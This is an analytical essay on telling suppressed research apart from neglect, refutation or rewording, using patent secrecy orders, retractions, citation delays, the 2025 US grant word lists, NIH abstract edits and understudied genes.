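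New words in patent titles provide further evidence for this period. Gross found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents from July 1940 to June 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Among non-contractors, new stems from secret patents of 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than other new stems, while those from secret patents of 1943 and 1944 appeared in more. This matches the citation results but rests on a small number of secret stems.

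Gross also tracked how often new words from secret and open patents appeared in the full text of open patents and in Google Books. Before 1945, the frequencies of the two groups of words followed similar paths. In 1945 the words from secret patents became much more common in both corpora, and the difference lasted until at least 1955. Words from patents that reviewers had considered and left open showed no such increase. The secrecy orders probably account for only part of the difference, because other wartime security rules had covered the same technologies and many of them had new uses in peacetime.

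A smaller test used the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of new chemical terms from unreviewed patents appeared in them, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer detectable. Product catalogues can thus show a temporary gap that citations miss, at least in an industry that sells its inventions under their technical names.

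### Orders in peacetime

The wartime comparison shows the effect of longer secrecy, but not the effect of keeping an invention secret instead of public. To study that, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, used secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which last a year unless agencies renew them. They identified 2,542 patents from 1982 to 2000 that had been secret and were later published.

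A secret patent cannot receive outside citations until its release, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues counted citations to the older patents it built on. Suppose a new antenna improves on an older one, and the government makes the new design secret. Engineers can still read the older patent, but they cannot see the improvement or build on it. If such improvements usually lead to more work in the same line, the older patent should collect fewer citations than a similar patent whose successor was published.

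They matched each older patent to others of the same class and year that had received the same number of citations by the start of the secrecy order. The main analysis compares 505 patents whose successors were kept secret for more than three years with 1,244 whose successors were open. Both groups had averaged 2.81 citations before the order. During the secrecy period, the patents with secret successors averaged 2.33 new citations and those with open successors averaged 3.72.

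After adjusting for other features of the patents, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate a loss of 1.35 citations. They report this as 41% because they divide by the average for both groups together, which the secrecy had already lowered. The loss is about 36% of the open group's average. A statistical model designed for counts gives a loss of 29%.

Their checks make other explanations less likely. Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because the Patent Office published nothing before grant and took about two years to examine an application. Patents with similar text also became rarer, so the result does not depend only on how examiners chose citations. Relative to the averages, many more citations were lost from companies without defence research contracts than from companies with them. This agrees with the wartime result for contractors. Perhaps people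 inside the defence industry had other ways to learn about secret work.

In the five years after release, the patents with secret successors still gained fewer citations than the others, averaging 1.34 against 2.51. The gap Gross found fades among later patents, but the two studies start counting at different times and count citations to different patents, so they do not necessarily conflict.

Even an effect this large is of little use for judging a single patent. Citation counts for the patents with open successors had a standard deviation of nearly 6, so many of these patents received one citation or none for ordinary reasons. An analyst would need about 100 patents in each group before the raw difference exceeded two standard errors. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could form the groups because the Patent Office's files show which applications had been secret.

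### Retracted and refuted work

Citations to a paper usually fall after a journal retracts it. Shuai and colleagues identified 2,659 retracted articles from 1980 to 2014 and found that the fall was steepest after proven misconduct. For example, *Science* retracted Woo Suk Hwang's fabricated papers on human stem cells in 2006. Citations to the 2004 paper and to Hwang then declined, but citations to his university did not.

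Retraction is easy to distinguish from secrecy because a public notice gives the date and often the reason. The timing of citations also helps. A retracted paper loses citations after a period in which people could read it, and half of the retractions came within two years of publication. A secret patent has no outside citations until its release. Shuai and colleagues also found that the damage from retraction did not seem to spread to related papers, whereas the peacetime secrecy orders reduced citations to the patents that the secret inventions built on.

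Scientists often refute a result without a formal notice. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories could not consistently reproduce the result, as Citizendium's *Cold fusion* explains. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 320 publications on cold fusion in 1990, 96 in 1992 and 20 in 2001.

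A citation classification by KTH, a Swedish university, offers some support for the common view that the researchers who remained in cold fusion are a small group who cite one another. It places 1,059 papers in a cold fusion cluster, and the ten core articles draw between 63% and 100% of their counted references from inside it. These figures overstate how closed the field is, because KTH selects core articles partly for having a high share of such references.

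Co-authorship suggests a less tightly knit group. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) describes how the number of collaboration links in a field grows roughly as *N* to the power α, where *N* is the number of authors. A field that grows tenfold has about 58% more links per author if α is 1.2, but no more than before if α is 1. Bettencourt and Kaiser's earlier study of several fields found values between 1.05 and 1.38 for most of them, and a value consistent with 1 only for cold fusion. Cold fusion researchers may have cited one another, but they did not increasingly work together as researchers in other fields did.

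Self-citation is not a general feature of refuted science either. Polywater was a supposed new form of water that Soviet scientists reported in 1962. Publications on it fell from 132 in 1970 to 5 in 1974. Ackermann (2005) found in *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature* that self-citations and uncited papers were insignificant in that field.

Publication counts alone would not distinguish a refuted field from a secret one, since papers on nuclear fission also disappeared after a burst of activity. Later citations are more useful, because in a refuted field they should include failed replications and criticism from outsiders. The remaining believers can also keep publishing. A government that had classified the subject would want to stop all of these publications.

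### Closed journals and absorbed ideas

When a journal closes, its old papers may become harder to find, particularly if no library or database keeps them available. An analyst can check for this by seeing whether citations to the journal's papers on other subjects also fell after it closed. If they all did, the closure is the likely cause, but it is a poor explanation if citations fell for only one subject. Authors still have copies of their own papers and may go on citing them, so a closure could leave a paper with self-citations but few others, as one would also expect from secrecy.

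Very successful ideas can also stop attracting citations. Physicists rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper when they mention general relativity. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, call such mentions hidden citations. They used language analysis to find phrases that clearly refer to a particular discovery, and identified 343 physics topics where people used the phrase without citing any of the papers that introduced the idea.

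The founding papers had on average about one hidden citation for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The probability that a paper mentioning an idea also cites its source falls by about 20% over twenty years. This probability is lower for ideas that are mentioned more often, but it is almost unrelated to the founding papers' citation counts.

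Counting how often an idea's terms appear distinguishes an absorbed idea from one kept secret. An absorbed idea has many mentions and relatively few citations, while an effective secrecy order keeps both rare. Hidden citations also become more common as an idea ages, whereas secrecy removes the early citations. In the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60% of hidden citations were in papers that cited another work which did cite the source, so following references back one more step would find many of them.

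This test works only for ideas with a distinctive name. Without one, the analyst has no phrase to count, and an absorbed idea may look the same as a forgotten one.

### Papers recognised decades later

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity took about three decades to be accepted. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists conservatism, errors of judgement and the time a discipline needs to mature among the known causes of such delays, and any of these can delay acceptance without anyone hiding the work.

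Ke and colleagues measure delayed recognition with a "beauty coefficient", named after the sleeping beauties of fairy tales. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they take the line's value minus the actual citations and divide by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum:

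*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations at age *t*, and ℓₜ is the value of the line. Suppose a paper has no citations at ages 0 to 3 and then 12 at age 4. The line takes the values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, so *B* is 3 + 6 + 9 = 18. If the 12 citations came at age 8 instead, with none before, *B* would be 42. If citations rose steadily along the line, *B* would be 0. The awakening year is the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line. In the first example this is age 3, the year before the citations arrive.

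"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" calculated *B*, a measure of delayed recognition, for more than 22 million papers. It found no value that separates sleeping beauties, which go largely uncited for years before attracting sudden interest, from ordinary papers. Many slept for more than fifty years, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson slept for over a century. Randomly shuffling citations among physics papers produced a highest value of 30, compared with 1,722 for one real paper from 1951. Long silences followed by sudden interest are therefore much more common than a simple model of chance would predict, even in the open literature.

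The date of publication best separates a sleeping paper from a secret one. People could read Pearson's paper all along. A secret patent has a long delay between application and publication, and both dates are on record. Gross found two wartime applications on cryptography that the Patent Office granted only in 2000. Shorter delays are weak evidence, because ordinary American applications could also stay secret until grant, which took about 3.5 years on average in 2000 (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018, *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*). A new law required publication after 18 months for applications filed from late November that year.

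An analyst without such dates could check whether many items awoke together, as expected after a mass release. But Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme sleepers in physics fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. A simultaneous awakening would therefore be better evidence of a release if it included unrelated subjects.

It also helps to search more than one corpus. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delayed recognition for 852,919 papers, once using citations from other papers and once using citations from patents. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.09. A paper that scientists ignored for years may have been cited normally by inventors, which would rule out secrecy.

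A neglected paper can start to attract citations without anyone following up its research. In 2004 a study of delayed recognition used a neglected physics paper as an extreme example. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* reports that people in fields such as management science and marketing have since cited the physics paper when writing about delayed recognition.

### Self-citation without outside citation

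An invention that its owner keeps citing but outsiders never cite may have been known only to its owner. Gross's study, the main evidence for this pattern, supports the narrower claim that the length of secrecy affected outside citations but had no detectable effect on self-citations. Gross used that result to check whether selection could explain the main finding. The study did not test whether the pattern could identify secret patents in a mixed collection, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues left self-citations out of their counts.

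Secrecy can also drive owners away from their own inventions. Gross found that companies were less likely to keep patenting in a technology after the war if the government had made a large share of their applications in it secret. Among non-contractors, having all applications made secret, rather than almost none, lowered the probability of patenting in that technology between 1946 and 1950 by about 40 percentage points. Once a company leaves a technology, it files no new patents there that could cite its old ones.

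The same pattern appears without secrecy. Shuai and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found that most citations to retracted papers after retraction come from the papers' own authors. Obscurity would have a similar effect. If an author cites their own old paper once and nobody else does, all of its citations are self-citations. A high share of self-citations may therefore show only that a paper has few citations.

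Self-citations also help little while a secrecy order is in force, because the secret patent is not in the corpus and the owner's follow-on patents may be secret too. By the time an analyst can count them, the patent's dates are usually available and give better evidence. Continued self-citation has so far been found in one wartime programme, and is therefore not yet a usable signature. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' method could be used to test it again on the patents from 1982 to 2000, if someone counted self-citations separately and compared them with self-citations to retracted papers and to obscure patents that were never secret.

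## Shifts to vaguer or substitute wording

Publication counts, concept maps and citations all depend on finding the relevant papers, which searches do by matching words. A topic can therefore seem to shrink when researchers keep studying it but describe it differently, as the founders of health physics did when they chose a vague name. The best modern evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies began screening grants for particular words in 2025.

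### Three changes behind one falling count

Suppose 100 grant abstracts mention "climate change" one year and only 40 of them do the next. Of the 60 projects that no longer use the phrase, 20 have dropped the subject, 25 now mention "extreme weather" and 15 refer only to "environmental conditions". Use of the phrase has fallen by 60%, but only 20% of the projects have dropped the subject.

| What the researchers did | Old term | Specific substitutes | Two versions of the same document |
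|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the topic | Falls | No change | Aims or methods change |
| Used a substitute term | Falls | Rise | Same aims under another name |
| Described the work more generally | Falls | No change | Same aims with less detail |

Tracking substitutes would reveal the 25 projects on extreme weather, but it could not separate the 20 that stopped from the 15 that became vague. The analyst also has to know which substitutes to look for, either from the researchers or from the words that replace the old ones in revised documents. A substitute can also become more common when nobody is avoiding another phrase, as "extreme weather" would after a run of bad storms.

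Paired documents are two versions of the same text, such as a grant's abstract in successive years. Because the project and the investigator stay the same, a change in which projects win funding can't explain a difference between the versions. However, this method covers only projects that survive, so it misses cancelled grants, which have no second version, and proposals that nobody dared to submit.

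A third method, context classification, filters out irrelevant uses of a word. In a study of political pressure, a simple count would include economists' references to "equity" in companies and a "race" between firms. A human reader or a language model can exclude these by judging each use from the surrounding text. But if the classifier is given only papers that contain the listed words, it will miss papers that use substitutes.

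### The word lists of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and what the administration called "gender ideology". Federal agencies then began searching grants and other documents for related words. There was no single official list, but in March The New York Times compiled a list of 197 terms, counting variants such as "bias" and "biased" separately. It includes "women", "climate crisis" and "racial justice", as well as ordinary words such as "status" and "historically".

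*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that in March 2025 the NIH told its programme officers to review awards before releasing money. If a project did not support DEI but its text contained DEI language, the officers were to ask for a new version without that language. A federal court struck down these directives in June.

The NIH introduced a text-analysis tool in December 2025 that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms. NIH employees say that nobody has given them the list, according to Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026). Researchers who must guess which terms will cause trouble may avoid more than they need to, and an analyst working from a published list would miss some of the resulting changes in wording. *GrantCheck* presents an AI tool that helps universities check draft proposals for discouraged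 terms, which may lead scientists to avoid those terms without ever having read a list.

### Deleted words in NIH grants

In a study in *The BMJ*, which BMJ Group summarised in December 2025, Mehta and Jena counted how often words from published lists appeared in 17,701 new NIH grants. The rate fell 51% between October and November 2024, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words. In 1,967 pairs of abstracts from the same grants in 2024 and 2025, the listed words disappeared ten times as often as control words. The pairs are stronger evidence, because a fall across all new grants could also occur if the NIH funded different projects. Mehta and Jena did not separate the words by subject, and the published figures do not show whether the research changed along with the abstracts.

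The 51% fall from October to November is also hard to interpret, because the rate fell by only 25% over the whole period from January 2024 to June 2025. If the rate in June 2025 was still close to November's, then the rate in January 2024 was about 7.2, and October's 11.11 was unusually high. If the rate in January 2024 was as high as October's, it must have recovered to about 8.3 by June 2025. In either case, the monthly fall exaggerates the lasting change.

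The fall also came about two months before the executive orders, possibly because applicants or the NIH anticipated them. On 9 October, the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a list of about 700 keywords it had used to search for DEI grants, and Trump won the election on 5 November. However, the NIH usually takes most of a year to turn an application into an award, so applicants had probably written most of November's abstracts long before the election. For anticipation to explain the fall, they or the NIH would have had to revise the abstracts shortly before the award.

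Someone may also have edited the abstracts later. The NIH's public database keeps neither the earlier text of a summary nor the date of an edit. Xie and colleagues looked at continuing awards that the NIH had issued before 20 January 2025, and found that 22.8% of the summaries with flagged words had changed since the previous year, compared with 0.8% of the others. They conclude that the summaries were revised after the awards were issued. A count made in mid-2025 could therefore miss words that a grant had contained the previous November.

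Later editing probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If new awards were revised at the same rate, and every revision removed every listed word, the count would drop by about 23%, less than half the 51% fall. Editing could have had a larger effect if the summaries with the most flagged words were the most likely to be revised. But October's awards were just as open to later editing as November's, so editing alone would not produce a sharp break between the two months. A different mix of projects might produce one, especially as the NIH tends to make few new awards in October, the start of its fiscal year.

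### What the edits did to the research

Xie and colleagues compared summaries of continuing NIH awards from the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Of 5,461 projects whose 2024 summary contained at least one of the 235 terms, 39.7% had lost every such term a year later, compared with 0.08% the year before. The editors paid attention to meaning, since only 2.4% of summaries lost the term when the only match was an incidental use such as "a minority of cells".

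Some of the edits made descriptions recognisably vaguer. In an invented example, "diabetes in Hispanic adults" would become "diabetes in adults". Xie and colleagues compared groups that the orders or the NIH's guidance had singled out, such as Hispanic and Black people, with groups they had not, such as veterans and caregivers. In revised summaries, about 48% of the sentences naming a singled-out group were kept but lost the group's name, compared with 0.2% for the other groups. A general trend toward shorter or simpler abstracts would not produce such a difference.

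Reviewers compared both versions of 70 summaries that had lost a racial or ethnic group's name to see whether anything else had changed. In 49, the edit had also changed an aim, outcome or other part of the study that concerned the group. In 20, it had changed only the wording, and the remaining summary had been completely rewritten. Two reviewers often disagreed before a third decided, so the exact split is uncertain, but most of the edits changed more than the wording.

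A reworded aim doesn't prove that the research changed, so Xie and colleagues checked clinical trial registrations, which the reviews did not cover. Where a summary had dropped a group's name, 4.5% of the linked trials had stopped early by September 2026, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged. The difference was larger for eligibility rules. Among trials that had named the group in those rules, 7 of 45 no longer did where the summary had dropped the name, compared with 5 of 105 where it was unchanged. Both differences could be due to chance, and investigators don't always keep registrations up to date, so it remains unclear how many projects changed.

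Using a funder's subject categories instead of word searches would not avoid the problem at the NIH, because software assigns the categories from the same text. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries kept the label, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The NIH's published spending on minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. In the part of that total that Xie and colleagues could trace, about a fifth of the net fall came from projects that still had funding but no longer named a racial or ethnic group and had lost the label.

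Rewording did not protect every topic. Of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7% were terminated at some point, compared with 4.8% of all awards, although most of these terminations may have been reversed by March 2026. The difference remained large after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of listed words in each award. They conclude that the pressure was on the population rather than the vocabulary. Comparing paired documents would understate the effect on this research because many of the projects had no second version.

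### Economists' working papers

The NIH could require new wording before releasing money, so its summaries don't show what wording researchers choose when nobody asks them to change it. Dominic Rohner, Oliver Vanden Eynde and Philine Widmer instead examined economists' working papers, which the government does not review. Economists usually circulate these before peer review, so their dates are close to when they were written.

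The February 2026 version of *Science under Threat* covers 14,412 papers from two research networks, one American and one European. It uses a language model to classify each listed word, based on the abstract it appears in, as concerning gender, race, the environment, economic inequality or something else. It mainly compares American universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) with other American universities, before and after the start of 2025.

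At the NSF-dependent universities, the probability that a paper used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others. When the economists compared papers by the same authors, the fall was 4.6 points, which could more easily be chance (*p* = 0.059). They found no significant change in two placebo comparisons between groups that the policy should not have affected differently, such as British universities with high and low shares of public research money. Papers on economic inequality did not become rarer either, although "inequality" was on the list. The subject was not the main political target, but a general change in economists' vocabulary would probably have affected it too.

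The November 2026 version of *Science under Threat* covers 28,081 papers through June 2026, many of them from a public preprint server. It measures dependence on all federal research money, not only the NSF's. The estimated fall is now 2.5 points (*p* = 0.052). For individual authors, classified by their own university, the fall is 1.2 points, which is well within chance. The new estimate is more reliable than the February one because it uses 7,621 papers from the more exposed group, whereas the February one used only 1,623 from NSF-dependent universities. It provides only weak evidence that individual economists changed their wording.

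The result also depends on using a language model to classify words by context. In both versions, the share of abstracts containing any listed word, whatever its meaning, did not fall significantly. Ordinary uses of "equity" and "bias" may have hidden a fall in the political ones. In the February version, the language model was told that the Trump administration had censored the word, which might have influenced its answers. But the instructions were the same for every university and year, so they are unlikely to have created a fall in only one group. For the newer version, which used a different model, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer checked the results against the subject codes that authors choose for their own papers. Of the papers that the model connected with gender, 35% had the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of the rest.

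To separate dropped topics from renamed ones, the study also used the model separately to identify what each abstract was about, without mentioning the list. At the more exposed universities, listed environmental words became rarer relative to other American universities (by 1.0 point, *p* = 0.061), but papers about the environment did not clearly decline. This looks like substitution, although the estimates are imprecise. The difference was visible only because the list covers environmental research so poorly. It includes "climate crisis" but not "climate change", and before 2025 just 25% of papers on the environment contained a listed word used in an environmental sense. For gender and race the figure was 85%, so measuring by listed words is nearly the same as measuring by topic, and comparing the two cannot show whether authors switched to other terms.

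About half of the estimated fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. The measure counts a paper only if it contains a listed word, so economists who kept these questions but removed every listed word would add to the fall, as would those who abandoned them.

The fall remained when the economists excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding. They take this as a sign of self-censorship, since researchers on the remaining papers had no federal grant for that work to protect. Pressure from university administrators could have had the same effect. The fall was no larger at universities that publicly closed or renamed diversity offices, but administrators can also give advice in private.

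### "Climate change" and "extreme weather"

The environmental news outlet Grist counted 889 NSF grants in 2023 that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts, and 148 in 2025. Grist reports this as a fall of 77%, but the two counts give a fall of 83%. A 77% fall to 148 would start from about 643 grants, so the percentage may refer to a different year. The article's chart uses 2021 as its baseline.

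The fall is large on either figure, but it does not measure renaming alone. Grist notes that NSF staff also approved fewer grants related to climate change. Its evidence for renaming is that "extreme weather" became more common over the same period, but the article does not give the number of grants that used that phrase. "Climate change" disappeared from 741 grants a year, so if "extreme weather" rose from 50 grants a year to 100, for example, it could have replaced "climate change" in at most 7% of them.

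Grist's interviews with scientists confirm that some renaming took place. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability" in grant proposals, and has seen projects that are obviously about climate change win approval as long as they avoid the phrase. At the Department of Agriculture's research service, managers told staff in March 2025 not to submit contracts containing any of more than 100 terms, about a third of them related to climate. Staff turned to "elevated temperatures" and "soil health" instead. One of them, Ethan Roberts, described a further step, in which a study of how the weather affects a crop disease becomes a study of the disease. It is then hard to tell whether the research has changed or only its description.

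A substitute term can remain in use after the pressure that produced it has ended. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms and flooding, began writing "coastal resilience" instead of "climate" during the first Trump administration and never went back. Physicists could publish their withheld fission papers within months of the restriction ending, but an old term may not return even if work on the subject never stopped. An analyst who waits for the old term to return could easily conclude that the research is still missing.

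The baseline can also mislead, because funders had rewarded some of the same words a few months earlier. Ford's team applied to the NSF in late 2024 with a line about consulting a diverse group of farmers, which Ford says the agency required at the time. After the change of government, the NSF asked the team to promise to consult "all American farmers" instead. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture said that a programme for growing plants without soil had carried a climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration. Xie and colleagues found that the share of NIH awards with at least one of the 235 terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and that the same investigators had begun to use the terms more. Part of the later fall may therefore reflect the removal of words that conveyed little about the research. Comparing 2025 with both 2015 and 2024 would help to show how much.

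### What researchers say they changed

Surveys can help distinguish researchers who dropped a topic from those who dropped only a word. In 2003, members of the US Congress questioned NIH grants on sexual behaviour and HIV, and a list of more than 250 grants reached the agency. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers whose grants were involved and collected 82 survey responses. About half of the sample said they now removed potentially controversial words from their proposals, a quarter had eliminated entire topics from their research, and four had moved to more secure jobs.

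These answers suggest that researchers change their wording about twice as often as they drop a topic, so a fall in the use of a term would greatly overstate how much research has stopped. However, the ratio comes from few people, since a quarter of 82 is about 20, and researchers who had felt the most pressure may have been more willing to answer. Kempner also studied people whose grants survived. In 2025 agencies cancelled grants as well as criticising them, so more researchers may have given up topics altogether.

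Researchers who remove words also make funding harder to track. After 2003, a keyword search could no longer show whether funding for sexual behaviour research had fallen, because researchers whose projects continued had stopped using the keywords.

### Computer science papers from China

Substitution is harder to establish when nobody has published a list. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, looked for it in research that Western governments consider sensitive. From about 2018, the United States and other countries imposed disclosure rules and funding restrictions on scientific work with China. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2014–2017 with those from 2019–2023, using about 9,000 papers with at least one Chinese address and 14,400 papers worldwide.

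According to the paper's summary, security-sensitive vocabulary declined in the Chinese papers while it rose worldwide, but the detailed results show a decline only in a cluster of terms, including "malware", "cryptography" and "jamming". On average, terms with both civilian and military uses rose by 122% in the Chinese papers, compared with 86% worldwide. "Drone" rose by 629% and "adversarial" by 435%.

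Wagner argues that authors were avoiding the sensitive words in this cluster, since several of its terms held steady or rose worldwide. However, of the eleven terms that fell in the Chinese papers, only "jamming", "surveillance", "swarm" and "cyber" rose worldwide, and "spoofing", which Wagner gives as an example, fell by 27%. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese papers, but its synonym "face recognition" fell by 31% in both groups. Someone trying to hide the subject would have avoided both phrases, so it is more likely that "facial recognition" was rare to begin with.

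Rare words can also distort an average of percentage changes. If one term falls from 100 uses to 50 and another rises from 1 to 10, the average change is +425%, although total use has fallen by 41%. Wagner's finding that civilian terms such as "agriculture" (up 1,580%) rose faster in the Chinese papers has the same problem, because readers cannot tell how many papers account for the increase without the underlying counts.

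Wagner calls the data preliminary and leaves open whether the research itself changed. Papers did not need a foreign co-author to be included, so the wording results are not specifically about international collaboration. A better test would compare Chinese papers with and without American co-authors, since the new rules put pressure mainly on papers with them.

### Innocent reasons for vague wording

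Descriptions become shorter as a field matures. Early papers on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, had to explain each step. Today an author can write that the team "amplified" the DNA, and biologists will understand. A search for the original description would therefore find fewer papers even as more researchers used the method. The same authors usually continue to publish on the subject, and textbooks give the full details, which would be unlikely if someone were trying to hide it.

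Patents are often vague on purpose. A lawyer may write "fastening means" instead of "screw" because the broader phrase also covers clips and glue, which makes the patent harder to get around. An analyst should therefore compare a vague patent with others of the same type and period. General language would be notable only if it suddenly became more common in patents on one technology, and even then the cause could be a court ruling on how broadly inventors may claim.

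The wording of grant abstracts also changes with fashion. Wilcox's *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications* reports that 130 promotional adjectives were on average nearly 15 times as common in funded NIH abstracts in 2020 as in 1985. Applicants who use more of their limited space for promotion have less left for specifics. But such a trend takes decades and should affect all subjects, so it doesn't explain well why a group of related words would vanish within a year.

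Language models are a more troublesome alternative explanation, because scientists began using them heavily in 2023, shortly before the word lists appeared. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* measures their influence on 15.1 million abstracts by extending each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024. The same kind of forecast can reveal a sudden drop in papers on a topic. The study looked for words that had become unexpectedly common, but the same calculation could find words that had become unexpectedly rare. The analyst would then have to check whether unrelated words of a similar style had also fallen, as expected if language models were the cause.

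Language models also seem to make proposals more alike. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the NSF and the NIH between 2021 and 2025. The researchers estimated how much of each text a language model had written, and measured how much its meaning differed from that of projects the same agency had funded the year before. A preprint of the study, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), reports that awards with high use of language models ranked lower in distinctiveness than awards with low use, by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH.

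The bland style of language models is probably not the explanation, because the average distinctiveness of existing abstracts hardly changed when the researchers had a model rewrite them. The comparison also allowed for differences between investigators, so the explanation is not simply that less original scientists use the models more. Perhaps people who draft a proposal with a model's help also accept more conventional ideas from it. A subject could then drift towards familiar topics and general terms without anyone having discouraged it. This drift should affect mentions of veterans and caregivers as much as mentions of the groups that the 2025 orders singled out, so it would not explain why NIH summaries lost the names of some groups and kept others.

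## Neglect and difficulty where nothing was suppressed

A signature of suppression is useful only if it seldom appears in topics that nobody suppressed. Human genes, neural networks and open problems in mathematics are good tests because the usual explanations for the lack of work or progress on them don't involve secrecy or bans. But all three show patterns that an analyst might take for suppression.

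### Human genes that few biologists study

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Biologists have had a nearly complete list of them since the early 2000s but still concentrate on a small fraction. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, report that 5% of these genes account for half of the publications. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reports that more than a third had almost no literature or known function after two decades of intense genetic research, and calls this part of the genome the "ignorome".

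Stoeger and colleagues tested whether a gene's own properties could explain the attention it gets. They trained a model on 430 features of each of 12,948 genes and used it to predict how many papers other genes would have. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. With only 15 of the features, it was still 0.61. Those 15 include how much RNA or protein the gene produces in various tissues, how long the gene is and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had long suspected that such features make some genes easier to study. For instance, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to find.

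Habit also influences which genes researchers study. The 16% of genes first reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on each gene's counterparts in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87. They estimate that studying every gene sufficiently would take at least five decades at the current pace.

Little-studied genes are often closely connected to heavily studied ones. AKT1 and AKT2, for example, belong to the same family, and in such families the first gene tends to have more papers than the second. Many little-studied genes also make proteins that work in the same complexes as those of well-known genes. A concept map would show such a gene as an almost empty point in a dense area, and one would expect a banned topic to look the same.

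Research money doesn't follow medical need closely either. A model based on the genes' features and on when scientists first reported their counterparts in other species predicted NIH funding with a correlation of 0.70. A model that used only known links between genes and diseases reached 0.43, and adding those links to the first model raised the correlation only to 0.73. Research and need therefore diverge among genes, where no law discourages the work, which weakens the argument that gun violence research must be suppressed because there is so little of it relative to the number of deaths.

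Comparing genes across species correctly indicates that research on the unstudied human genes was not suppressed. A restriction on human research would not apply to fruit flies, so a human gene whose study was suppressed should have well-studied counterparts in other species. Stoeger and colleagues found that when a human gene has no literature, its counterparts tend to have none either. The test doesn't work for genes that only humans have, which are even less studied than the rest, because they have no counterparts to compare.

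Comparing wording would be more misleading. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* looked for the stage of research at which these genes drop out. They are frequent hits in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, but the scientists running the experiments turn to better-known genes when they summarise and write up the results. Later studies don't return to the neglected ones. An analyst who compared the full list of hits with the finished paper would see gene names disappear, much as the names of some groups disappeared from NIH summaries, although nobody had asked for the genes to be removed.

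The COVID-19 pandemic gave biologists an urgent reason to look at unfamiliar genes. But *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers had ignored genes flagged by genome-wide data unless those genes were better studied than others before the pandemic. The study came too early to establish which of the flagged genes mattered. Still, it suggests that neglect can persist despite a sudden rise in interest, so an analyst shouldn't infer suppression from continued silence on an apparently urgent topic.

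Neglect and self-censorship are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Stoeger and colleagues warn that studying little-known genes may be a career risk for junior scientists. A young biologist who avoids an obscure gene for that reason behaves much like one who avoids a controversial subject, and the publication record would look the same.

### Neural networks after 1969

A perceptron is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in the late 1950s, along with a procedure for adjusting the weights after each mistake. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved that perceptrons cannot perform certain simple tasks.

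The usual textbook example is "exclusive or", where the machine should output yes only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold θ. The machine must output no when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must output yes when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed θ. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the machine also outputs yes when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. A network with an extra layer can do the task, but in 1969 there was no widely known practical way to train one.

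Research on neural networks declined, at least in the United States, and revived in the second half of the 1980s. Histories of the decline rely more on interviews and documents than on counts of papers, so its exact shape is uncertain. The shape matters because ordinary topics also fade. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) found that topics with few applications grew quickly and then declined exponentially over decades. By that standard, a collapse within two or three years would be unusual, but a decline over fifteen years would not.

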